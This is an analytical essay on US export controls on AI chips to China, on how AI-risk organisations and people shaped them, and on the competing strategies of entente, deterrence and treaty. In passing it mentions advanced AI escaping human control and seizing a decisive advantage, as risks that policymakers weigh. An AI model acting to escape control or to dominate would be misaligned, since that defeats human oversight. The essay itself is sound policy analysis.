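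The Wire China, which spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, reports that the team already had instructions during the presidential transition to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment. With Sullivan's backing, they extended the plan to cover AI chips and to stop foreign companies from filling the gap. Several former officials call Chhabra a key architect because he got the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to cooperate. Biden had approved the controls by early 2022. He told his team to "go for the jugular" in competing with China generally, but he wanted these controls to be narrow.

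Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that WIRED had earlier traced the key work to several people who overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, naming Matheny, Chhabra and Buchanan. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, which has since been renamed, so it is unlikely to exaggerate the foundation's role.

Government records show that Matheny brought Buchanan in from CSET under a law that lets agencies borrow university staff, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Georgetown kept paying his salary, and the government reimbursed the university each month. The newspaper presents this as a possible conflict of interest because Moskovitz funded CSET and had also invested in Anthropic, which later lobbied for the controls. Senator Ted Cruz complained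 in 2024 that large AI companies were using such arrangements to influence policy from the inside. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

The financial explanation doesn't fit the dates well, because Open Philanthropy launched CSET two years before Anthropic existed. Moskovitz has also said that any profit from Anthropic will go to philanthropy. But the ties became close. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reports that in 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who had recommended the CSET grant, was on Anthropic's board, though without a financial stake. Anyone arguing that the controls also suited Anthropic could point to people who had influence over both the controls and the company.

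### Would the government have acted anyway?

The US would very likely have imposed some chip controls without the AI risk community, because support for them didn't depend on worries about superintelligence. Swanson and Wong (2022) note that US intelligence reports had warned for years that American technology was helping China to develop advanced weapons and police its citizens. Trump's officials had already acted against Huawei, blacklisted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling its best machines to China. After the 2022 rules came out, members of both parties in Congress praised them, and Republicans asked for more.

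The NSCAI, chaired by former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, also recommended controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021. Its main concern was American security, but its recommendation wasn't completely independent of the safety-motivated analysts, because Matheny was one of the commissioners.

The officials' motives varied. Matheny clearly belongs to the AI risk community. Buchanan is harder to place, since he says he has worked his whole career to ensure that the United States leads China in AI and that the technology is safe. Open Philanthropy may have supported people who wanted controls for ordinary national security reasons, and staff who feared AI may have been only part of the reason the controls were adopted. A donor is still partly responsible for what the people it supports later do, especially when it pays to prepare them for government.

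CSET's alumni probably made the most difference to the controls on AI chips themselves. Earlier measures had mostly targeted particular Chinese companies and chipmaking machines, so a near-total ban on selling the best AI chips to a whole country came as a surprise. One industry consultant described the ban to The Wire China as "a strangling."

A dispute in 2023 suggests that different officials would have written weaker rules. When the government was closing the gap that Nvidia had exploited with the A800, the Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip basically equivalent to the A800. The White House and the three other agencies involved refused. Commerce issued the rules, and if it had also led their design, Nvidia might have kept much more of its Chinese business.

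Timing may matter even more. The officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy H100s, which were about to go into full production. Without people in the White House who thought compute would be decisive, the government might have waited until ChatGPT made AI urgent. Pressure from Congress would probably have led to a ban on AI chips eventually, but Chinese labs could have spent the intervening months stockpiling them.

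Sullivan and Biden could have stopped the plan for chip controls but chose not to. By the end of 2021 it was far enough along that Sullivan reportedly asked at a Christmas party why, if they were going to do this to China, they wouldn't do it to Russia. The United States used the same rule against Russia after it invaded Ukraine the following February. Probably nobody at Open Philanthropy had that use in mind in 2019.

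### *Jacobin*'s version of the charge

In May 2023, seven months after the rules came out, the socialist magazine Jacobin published *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, which argued that longtermists had been key players in the decision. Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority, and many people who hold it worry about AI. The article said longtermists had pressed the White House for years to be more aggressive towards China, because they feared advanced AI in the hands of authoritarian governments.

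In September 2020, Matheny urged a House committee to back multilateral controls on chipmaking equipment. Khan told the Senate in March 2021 that controls would help democracies lead in advanced chips, and he joined the National Security Council the next month. Carrick Flynn, who had also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote a CSET paper on export controls and was one of Khan's co-authors.

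The article was weaker where it counted Schmidt as a longtermist. A reader on a forum for effective altruists objected that Schmidt seemed to treat AI more like the atomic bomb, as a dangerous technology that America should develop first. Another reader countered that if people influenced by longtermism keep doing things that look harmful, one should think worse of longtermism in practice, and that saying they weren't real longtermists is no defense. Someone replied that Schmidt had been in the technology business for much longer than the longtermist movement had existed, so it could hardly take credit or blame for his views.

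The first reader also rejected the claim that the rules had devastated supply chains, because China had perhaps a tenth of the world's chip market or less and factories elsewhere had spare capacity. The article seemed to blame the controls for both a shortage of chips and a glut. But he accepted that CSET had contributed a great deal to the rules and that the rise in tension was fairly worrying. He thought that whether the work had been a good idea probably depended on how dangerous one considered AI.

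By February 2024, Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* had gone further, saying that the controls gave every sign of having been "carefully directed" by CSET. That overstates the evidence. CSET's former staff took their ideas into government, but there they worked for Sullivan and Biden, who had their own reasons for wanting a lead over China.

### Was CSET hawkish?

People close to the AI risk community also disagree about this. In a later forum discussion, one participant remembered CSET as known for opposing escalation. Its early research had shown that China's AI was less advanced than many in Washington believed, and effective altruists had supported the work because they thought exaggerated fears made an arms race more likely. The participant conceded that some of the same people had supported export controls, whose effect seemed more ambiguous.

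Another participant called the controls a central example of hawkishness, because everything they had read about the reasons for the controls concerned beating China in AI capabilities. This participant was grateful to Helen Toner, who moved from Open Philanthropy to CSET after studying AI in Beijing, for arguing against hawkish views, but said that many people at a recent AI security event had sounded very hawkish.

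The participants were partly using different definitions. The first participant answered that some supporters of the controls wanted to hold China back without speeding up American AI. They might want dominance over China and still oppose a crash programme to build AGI. A control that slows only the follower gives the leader more room to be careful. But officials in Beijing would see the restriction first and could see it as an attack, because they had no way of knowing that its supporters hoped the United States would use the time for safety.

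Both memories of CSET could therefore be accurate. A researcher who corrects an inflated estimate of China's progress can also recommend controls that would keep China behind. But the recommendations had more effect because they became law, whereas the corrections had to compete with many other reports.

Two readers gave their impressions of where tougher views on China came from, but no further evidence. One suggested that people adopt these views after they start working in Washington, where it is a disadvantage to believe both that AI will be very powerful and that there is no hurry to beat China to it. The other remembered that the argument for beating China was mainstream in the whole community just before ChatGPT came out. If so, CSET's staff had no need to learn it from the government.

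CSET's spokesperson told Politico that the center is completely independent in its research and recommendations. Horizon's director said that the fellowship doesn't pursue particular policies or select people for their views on long-term AI risk. According to an August 2022 document, the programme would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, but it didn't expect any particular worldview.

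### The fight with Nvidia

Trump's return in January 2025 moved much of the argument outside the government. Anthropic wrote to the new administration, urging it to keep the export controls. The administration withdrew Biden's worldwide framework but kept the main limits on China to use in bargaining. In August it reversed a ban on selling China the H20, a weakened Nvidia chip, in exchange for 15% of the revenue. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had learned to deal directly with the president instead of the officials who used to write the rules.

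Dario Amodei had become a leading champion of the controls, according to ICLE, a law and economics think tank. Chhabra, one of the main architects of the 2022 rules, went to work for Anthropic, and he now defends the rules on behalf of a frontier lab whose Chinese competitors they hold back. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he says the company stresses export controls because it expects hardware to be America's advantage for the next several years. The controls serve Anthropic's interest as well as its stated principles, though that doesn't make his argument wrong, and he held the same view in government. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group led by the former congressman Brad Carson, has also campaigned for tighter controls.

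Nvidia was the main opponent of the controls. It called them misguided and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. It had a lot to lose, and China's share of its revenue had already fallen from 21% in 2022 to 13% in 2024. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. A trade association whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also opposed stronger controls.

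In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more capable chip than the H20. Some critics of the decision had no evident connection to AI safety. Alan Estevez, who ran export controls under Biden and now works at the law firm Covington, warned that access to advanced chips would help China narrow the gap in AI (Covington, 2026).

Opponents of the sales then turned to Congress. By July 2026, three bills from members of both parties were due to join the annual defence bill, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*:

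- The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation ahead of the H200, to China for at least 18 months.
- The MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, including a ban on sales to China of an older but still sophisticated type of ASML machine.
- The Chip Security Act would make it easier to detect when chips have been smuggled.

China's embassy in Washington rejected the plan and accused the United States of using trade as a weapon. Mills (2026) reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that the two companies lobbied the White House to remove or soften the provisions.

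Nvidia's position weakened badly in November, when a scandal broke over chips that may have reached China through the Singapore-based company Megaspeed. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire 2026) reports that Megaspeed had no customers and only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, but later bought billions of dollars of AI chips. It had become a certified Nvidia cloud provider four days after its ownership moved to a new Singaporean company. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he probably became aware around 2025 that some chips might be being smuggled into China, but hadn't known what Megaspeed was doing. He didn't say how many chips Megaspeed had received.

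On 16 November the administration issued a rule that did much of what supporters of the controls had asked for. It requires licences for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It also stops Chinese companies from renting large numbers of chips they aren't allowed to buy. Renting had been a way round the controls since 2022, because a lab in Beijing could use a chip in Malaysia over the internet.

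Safety groups don't deserve most of the credit or blame for this turn. The three bills were moving before the scandal, and traditional hawks were pushing hard for them. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, argues that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while it protects loopholes for China. Its case for controls is about winning and doesn't depend on a theory of AI catastrophe. The community's early work had helped make chips the centre of American policy on China, but by 2026 the policy had many other defenders.

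Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach the three bills to the defence package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed. McGuire, who helped develop the original controls and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, expects Congress to pass all three by the end of the year.

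## The safety case for keeping a democratic lead

People who fear an AI catastrophe have their own reasons for wanting China to stay behind, and some of them have no interest in winning a race. They make four main arguments:

- A large lead gives whoever holds it time to be careful.
- An authoritarian state could use AGI to make its rule permanent.
- A few powerful developers are easier to supervise, or to bring into an agreement, than many.
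- Chip controls slow one side without speeding up the other, and the same supply chain could later help to verify a treaty.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued much of this case in a series of essays since 2024. Others accept only one or two of the arguments, and they often disagree with him about what a lead is for.

### Time to be careful

The argument is that a lead is worth having because the leading developer can give up some of it to deal with safety problems. Suppose a developer is two years ahead of its nearest rival when its newest model starts to behave alarmingly. It can stop for six months to study the problem and still be well ahead. If it were only two months ahead, the same pause would leave it four months behind a rival that might not stop.

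In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* applied this reasoning to countries. He thinks it is impossible to stop AI or even slow it down much, because authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies stopped, and nobody has a way to enforce an agreement. But he thinks democracies could slow down slightly if they deny autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment, which would give them a buffer to "spend" on building AI more carefully. Laws and industry standards would restrain the race between companies within democracies.

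Democracies can't use their whole lead over China for safety work if they also want to stay ahead. Amodei wants them to stay far enough ahead to win comfortably, and he doubts that export controls can hold China back for more than a few years, because after that it will make its own chips. If the lead is two years and a comfortable margin is one, only one year is available for safety work.

A lead over China also does not by itself slow OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which still compete with one another. The argument works only if rules at home accompany the controls abroad, and Amodei complained in January that American policymakers had largely rejected both. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed binding rules modelled on aircraft regulation. Outside testers would check the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research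 that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release.

By September he was calling for frontier development to slow down. That request is some evidence against the suspicion that the buffer was only ever an excuse for staying ahead, though a company gives up much less by asking everyone to slow down than by slowing down alone.

### What an autocrat could do with AGI

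Today's autocrats depend on soldiers, police officers and informers, who sometimes refuse orders. Amodei fears that AI could replace these people. He describes swarms of armed drones that follow citizens, systems that read every message and list everyone who disagrees with the government, and propaganda that shapes a person's opinions over years. A regime with these tools would need almost no one's cooperation, so its people might never be able to overthrow it.

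Such a regime could also threaten other countries. Amodei compares a war between a country with powerful AI and one three years behind to a fight between Second World War marines and medieval swordsmen. He isn't sure that nuclear weapons would protect the weaker side, because AI might find hidden submarines or manipulate the people who operate the weapons. He would worry even if several AI powers reached a stable balance, because each government could still repress its own population.

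He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party because China is second only to the United States in AI and already runs a high-tech surveillance state, which it has used against the Uyghurs. He adds that the Chinese people are the most likely victims.

This argument assumes that AI will do what its owners want. If nobody can control AGI, it hardly matters which country builds it. The strength of the argument therefore depends on whether an AI catastrophe or permanent authoritarianism seems more likely. One reader made this point in a comment on *The Hopium Wars* (2024), an essay by the physicist Max Tegmark that calls Amodei's strategy a suicide race. The reader put Amodei's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5–25%, and guessed that he sees a 50–75% chance of permanent authoritarianism if nobody acts to prevent it. A gap like that would explain how two people can both fear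 AI and still disagree about whether to race.

The argument also relies on democracies staying democratic. Amodei ranks them second among possible abusers, behind the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies, and he admits that some of their safeguards are eroding. He wants them to rule out mass surveillance and propaganda at home. In June he added a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. Without such limits, an American lead would protect much less against the kind of government he fears.

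### Fewer developers to watch

Some supporters of chip controls care less about who leads than about how many countries can build dangerous AI. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply to the claim that the controls shouldn't count as safety work, argues that AI becomes more dangerous as it spreads, so controls reduce the danger by limiting its spread.

The reply accepts this reasoning but points out that people can agree that few should control powerful AI without agreeing on who those few should be. According to the essay, American researchers often assume that it should be the United States and its allies, and some have taken for granted that Chinese colleagues would support the controls too.

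The essay compares chip controls to nuclear policy, in which governments try to stop the spread of weapons while cooperating on reactor safety and waste. It recommends the same combination for AI, with different organisations doing each job so that the people talking to Chinese companies aren't the ones restricting them. It concedes that current Chinese models seem well below the level at which they would be dangerous, so the safety reason for holding them back isn't obvious. It suggests banning chip sales but letting Chinese companies rent computing power, with checks for dangerous uses. The American rule of November 2026, by contrast, restricted rentals as well.

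The 2013 model from the Future of Humanity Institute provides some support for wanting fewer developers. When its teams don't know anyone's capability, going from three teams to two makes the remaining ones safer, as long as their enmity rises by less than half. An increase from 0.5 to 0.75, for example, cancels the benefit. A chip ban is an unfriendly act that may increase enmity without removing China from the race.

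### How much lead chip controls can buy

Chip controls appeal to people who fear a race because, in principle, they can widen a lead without anybody training models faster. A crash programme to build AGI would widen it by speeding up the leader. But when chips are scarce, controls speed up the leader a little too, because a chip that Nvidia can't sell in China may go to an American lab instead.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks and cost less to train. The export controls seemed to have failed, but Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that they now mattered even more. He reasoned that when training becomes cheaper, companies spend the savings on training smarter models, so the country with more chips keeps its advantage. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things to need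 millions of chips, and reports put DeepSeek's stock at about 50,000, worth roughly $1 billion. He thought smugglers might hide a trade of that size but would struggle to hide one of $10 billion or $100 billion. The Megaspeed affair, which involved billions of dollars of chips that may have reached China, falls between these amounts.

Later that year, in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander compared the effects of chip controls and safety rules. He accepted for the sake of argument that there was a race, and put America's total compute at about ten times China's.

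To estimate the cost of safety rules, he started with the budgets of METR and a similar non-profit, Apollo Research, which he put at about $5 million and $15 million a year. A large company might spend $25 million on similar tests. Training OpenAI's next big model would probably cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add about 0.1%. People at AI labs told him that delay and complexity would raise that to about 1%. He allowed another 1% for possible later rules, such as requiring outside audits and chips that report their location. A company that could have trained a model 10 times as large as China's best could then train one about 9.8 times as large.

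Alexander also wrote that a tenfold compute advantage is worth a lead of one to two years. If each further tenfold increase adds the same length of time, T, an r-fold advantage gives a lead of T × log₁₀ r. A 2% increase in cost would then shorten the lead by three to six days.

Chip policy has a much larger effect. Alexander used projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026:

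| Policy | US additions compared with China's | Equivalent lead |
|---|---|---|
| Controls hold and smuggling stops | 31 times | 18–36 months |
| Smuggling continues | 10 times | 12–24 months |
| The US sells China advanced chips | 1.7 times | 3–6 months |

(The last column applies the formula above to his figures. They describe chips added in a single year, not each country's whole stock, so the real lead would take time to move this far.)

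If these numbers are even roughly right, people who oppose safety rules for fear of losing to China should worry far more about chip sales. Alexander's main example of someone who worried more about safety rules than chip sales was David Sacks of the White House.

His arithmetic covers only rules that would cause little delay, though. The slowdown Amodei wants the lead to allow would take much more of it. Stopping for six months would use up a quarter to a half of a tenfold lead, and all of a 1.7-fold one. So the comparison supports chip controls more strongly than it supports the view that safety measures would barely reduce the lead.

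### Rohit Krishnan's reply

The writer Rohit Krishnan, in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, agrees with most of Alexander's premises but not his conclusion. He thinks safety work can't be separated from everything else a company does. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in its legal department, but in his view they slow the business down by much more than 2.5%. If AI can improve itself, speed matters even more.

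Krishnan also doubted that China would stay relaxed about superintelligence. Alexander had described a Chinese plan to accept being a year or two behind in models and win by putting AI into factories, robots and drones. Krishnan said that DeepSeek's chief executive already believes in superintelligence, and that the Chinese government is very good at redirecting money when it sees an opportunity.

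Krishnan is probably right that counting testers' salaries misses the real cost, but he gives no way to measure it. Alexander's 1% already includes a tenfold allowance for such friction. If the true cost were 20% of training instead of 2%, the same formula would give a loss of one to two months, which is noticeable but still far less than the loss from chip sales. Krishnan's objection is more serious for rules that delay a release directly, because a three-month wait for approval holds up the release for three months even if the tests are cheap.

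The two men hardly disagree on chips. Krishnan thinks embargoes are probably good, even though they help Huawei. He advises people to stop arguing for or against safety regulation in general and say which rule would help in which future. He writes that if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, losing the race would make America like Europe, which isn't so bad, but if AI becomes something like a god, the loss would be permanent.

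### The entente strategy

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, combined several of these ideas into a plan that he called an entente strategy. It has four stages:

1. A coalition of democracies secures its supply chain, scales up AI quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.
2. It uses AI to gain military superiority. It also offers the benefits of AI to countries that support its efforts to promote democracy, much as the United States once shared civilian nuclear technology through Atoms for Peace.
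3. More countries join, which isolates the coalition's worst adversaries.
4. The adversaries eventually find it better to give up competing with the democracies, receive the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger enemy.

Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. He thought achieving this would be very difficult and would require great wisdom about when to make threats and when to make offers.

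In a footnote, Amodei attributes the name to a forthcoming RAND paper that laid out roughly the same strategy. Jason Matheny, formerly of CSET, was running RAND at the time, and that December he and three others published a related proposal, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024). It urged the United States and its allies to "secure democratic advantage in the domain of frontier AI". It took no position on how soon AGI would arrive or how dangerous it would be, but called for the coalition to prepare both for hostile governments with advanced AI and for AI that escapes control.

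Not all RAND researchers favour the entente. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course its development takes, rather than try to win the race or restrict the pace of progress.

Neither the 2024 description of the entente nor the DeepSeek essay mentions slowing down for safety. In the DeepSeek essay, Amodei expected the crucial systems to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. He wrote that if China could get millions of chips, both countries would have powerful AI, and China might pull ahead by directing more of its talent and industry towards military uses. If it couldn't, he thought the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI can help to build better AI. In a footnote, he explained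 that he wanted to prevent military dominance, not to deny anyone the benefits in science and medicine.

In these essays, Amodei first argued for a lead on grounds of power and values, and only in January 2026 presented it as time that could be used for caution. He may well have held both views from the start, but a reader in Washington or Beijing in early 2025 would have found an argument for winning but none for slowing down.

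Whether a temporary lead can become permanent is uncertain. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought that a lead of even a few months might be decisive if AI rapidly improved itself. A reader of Krishnan's essay disputed this kind of reasoning, arguing that a lab with a vastly better AI may still be only months ahead. A rival that starts later but improves faster could overtake it, unless the leader uses its advantage to hold others back, for instance by buying up the world's chips.

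Amodei's June 2026 version of the entente is more open and more detailed. Members would share chips freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate their safety rules, defend one another, spread the economic benefits and reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and admit other countries that met its standards. Amodei writes that ideally the whole world would eventually join. China could therefore join, but only by accepting terms that other countries had written.

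### Controls as a step towards a treaty

People can support the same chip ban with opposite goals. Suppose Beijing offered to limit the training of large models and allow inspections if Washington did the same. Someone who wants America to win would see the offer as a threat to its lead, while someone who wants a halt would see it as the best possible result and might gladly give up the ban in exchange.

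Senator Ted Cruz expressed the first view at a summit in September 2025. According to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*, he argued that the values of whichever nation wins will dominate AI, and that beating China should take priority over regulating AI safety. Amodei shares Cruz's worry about values but not his conclusion about regulation. At the same event, he called selling advanced chips to China "mortgaging our future as a country".

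MIRI holds the second view. In 2025 its researchers drafted an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and bans research leading towards superintelligence. Since the two countries don't trust each other, they would track AI chips and check how their owners use them. The researchers acknowledged that the political will for it didn't yet exist.

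This plan addresses Amodei's main reason for dismissing a halt, which is that there is no way to enforce one. Nearly all advanced chips come from a handful of companies, so inspectors could start with sales records to work out how many chips exist and where they went. Alexander notes that tags reporting a chip's location would help stop smuggling now and monitor an international pause later. He supports both uses, and says that people like him want to beat China because anyone who takes superintelligence seriously will be reluctant to let dictators have it.

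However, the controls can help bring about a treaty only for a limited time. The more chips China makes itself, the fewer of its chips an inspector could trace through Nvidia's records, and the less Beijing would gain from a promise to lift the controls. A president may also find that promise harder to make once Congress has written the controls into law. Supporters who want a treaty therefore need someone to start negotiating while the controls still hurt China, whereas those who want to win the race can keep them for as long as they work.

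Some proposals aim for both safety and a democratic lead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a US-led project with allied governments and companies, alongside an international agency and a non-proliferation treaty, both modelled on those for nuclear technology. One expected advantage of including allies is a clear lead over any Chinese state project. The chips, data centres and energy could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, or even trillions.

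### Deterrence instead of dominance

The best-known alternative to the entente from people worried about AI risk is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which starts from the danger of getting too far ahead and rejects a crash programme to monopolise superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's AI chief.

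"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a country rushing to build superintelligence threatens its rivals. If it loses control of the AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. Its rivals therefore have good reason to stop the project early by hacking its training runs or, in the extreme case, attacking its data centres. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and says that it already exists. It predicts that the threat of sabotage will deter any country from trying for a monopoly.

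To keep the threat from turning into a war, they recommend agreeing in advance on how each side will respond to provocations, building data centres far from cities, and giving rivals some view of what happens inside them. They also want governments to track advanced chips through inventories, shipment records and location features. These measures are mainly meant to keep the most dangerous systems from terrorists and small pariah states, which both Washington and Beijing have reason to want. For the last part of the strategy, competition, they want the United States to make advanced chips at home, in case it loses access to Taiwan's factories, and to adopt AI in its armed forces.

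This theory conflicts with the entente over how rivals would respond to a growing lead. Amodei wants military superiority so that rivals eventually accept the coalition's offer, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to act before then. They note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. If they are right, a growing lead gives its holder more time to be careful only until rivals decide that waiting is too dangerous.

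Their own plan depends on telling a dangerous project from an ordinary one. A training run that will produce superintelligence may look much like one that will produce a better chatbot, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Governments risk a war over a commercial product if they set the threshold for acting too low, and may act too late if they set it too high. To judge this well, each side would need close access to the other's largest data centres, much as it would under MIRI's treaty.

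## Who spread the story of a race with China

Americans began to say in 2017 that they could lose an AI race to China. The first to say so were mostly technology executives, defence contractors and officials, few of whom were thinking about an AI catastrophe. The AI risk community's main contribution came later, when its ideas persuaded people in Washington that whoever won the race might win it permanently.

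The fullest dated account is an article by the journalist Yi-Ling Liu, which Transformer published in May 2026. It draws on *When the Chips are Down*, a paper Liu wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim. Transformer discloses in the article that its main funder, Open Philanthropy's successor, also funds the centre where Liu is a resident journalist. The article puts most of the blame on technology companies, but it also lists groups that Open Philanthropy funded among those who seem to have shaped Biden's policy.

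### Companies and the Pentagon

In July 2017, China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence circles noticed immediately. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the coming contest to the space race.

That year, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and argued that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker in April 2026. Intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project, according to *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026). One official concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch.

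Farrow and Marantz also describe a scheme that OpenAI staff called the "countries plan". Page Hedley, the lab's policy and ethics adviser, had suggested a coalition of labs to prevent an arms race. By his account, Greg Brockman proposed instead that OpenAI raise money by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, described the goal as a prisoner's dilemma in which every country would have to fund OpenAI, because refusing would be dangerous. The executives dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting.

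If Altman counts as a member of the AI risk community, one of its members was telling officials about a Chinese race to AGI years before most people in Washington had heard of AGI. If he doesn't, the story started with a company asking for money. Either way, some of the strongest resistance to the countries plan came from staff who worried about safety.

Mark Zuckerberg used competition with China to argue against regulation, although in 2016 he had jogged around Tiananmen Square in an effort to charm the Chinese government. In 2018 he testified to the Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was found to have obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that the United States would fall behind Chinese companies if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition.

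Military suppliers, which wanted bigger budgets, warned of a race with China. Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, said that either America would own AI or its adversaries would. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. During this period, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. The warnings may not have caused these purchases, since the Pentagon had its own reasons to worry about China, but both companies profited from the policy they recommended.

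Some researchers objected early. In 2018 Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, and the philosopher Stephen Cave warned that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cites their work and argues that a race, real or imagined, makes safety precautions and cooperation less likely. Ó hÉigeartaigh was still criticising the race framing in 2026.

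### How the race acquired a finish line

In an ordinary technological rivalry, the follower can catch up. If a Chinese company had made the best facial recognition software in 2019, American companies would have lost sales, but they could have made something better in 2021. Three ideas that became popular in Washington after ChatGPT's release made AI look different:

- **Short timelines:** AGI will arrive within a few years.
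- **Fast takeoff:** Once it arrives, AI will improve very quickly, because it can do the research that improves it.
- **Decisive strategic advantage:** Whoever gets there first will be able to dominate everyone else.

None of these claims is enough on its own. If AGI is near but improves slowly, the country that is behind will have it soon after the leader. If it improves quickly but doesn't enable the leader to defeat a nuclear power, the leader gets richer without dominating anyone. If it is fifty years away, officials have no reason to hurry. Together, the claims imply that a lead of a few months could settle the balance of power permanently, and that governments must act now.

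These ideas came largely from the AI risk community. Nick Bostrom examined fast takeoffs and decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014), and members of the community had argued about timelines for years. They mostly discussed such an advantage as a danger, whoever held it. But a security official could easily read the same analysis as a reason to make sure America held it.

It isn't clear exactly when the ideas reached the Biden administration. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology, writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that people who had worried generally about the misuse of AI in 2021 and 2022 came to focus on China. They feared that China would misuse AI and gain an unspecified advantage if it reached AGI first. The United States would therefore help its own companies pursue AGI while slowing China down. Transformer says concern about AGI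 helped motivate the chip controls of October 2022, but that senior officials became much more concerned after ChatGPT appeared the following month. Both accounts could be right if a few officials from CSET and the National Security Commission on AI already held these ideas and ChatGPT made their colleagues take them seriously.

The movement of people from those organisations into the White House is well documented, but it is harder to show that their ideas about AGI changed a particular decision. Transformer says only that a group including Eric Schmidt, his Special Competitive Studies Project, CSET and RAND "appear to have shaped" the administration's thinking. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reproduces the most vivid evidence, an Axios report from the administration's last days that Biden's top officials, in private, calculated every move to keep China from "beating us to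 the AI punch". Those are the reporters' words, and they don't explain why the officials cared so much. A traditional China hawk could have had the same priority without thinking about superintelligence.

Several of Donald Trump's advisers rejected the idea that AGI was near. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, called it a harmful distraction that had been "effectively proven wrong". Yet the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan begins by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. David Sacks redefined victory as a world that runs on American technology instead of China's. Politicians therefore didn't need the AI risk community's ideas to believe in a race. The ideas seem to have mattered more for how the government tried to win it. Selling chips to China helps it win a race to AGI, whereas refusing to sell them loses customers in a race for market share.

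### China as an argument against regulation

In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Many people in the AI risk community supported it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would let China take the lead. Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, had already written that the greatest risk of AI was that China would achieve global dominance and the West would not.

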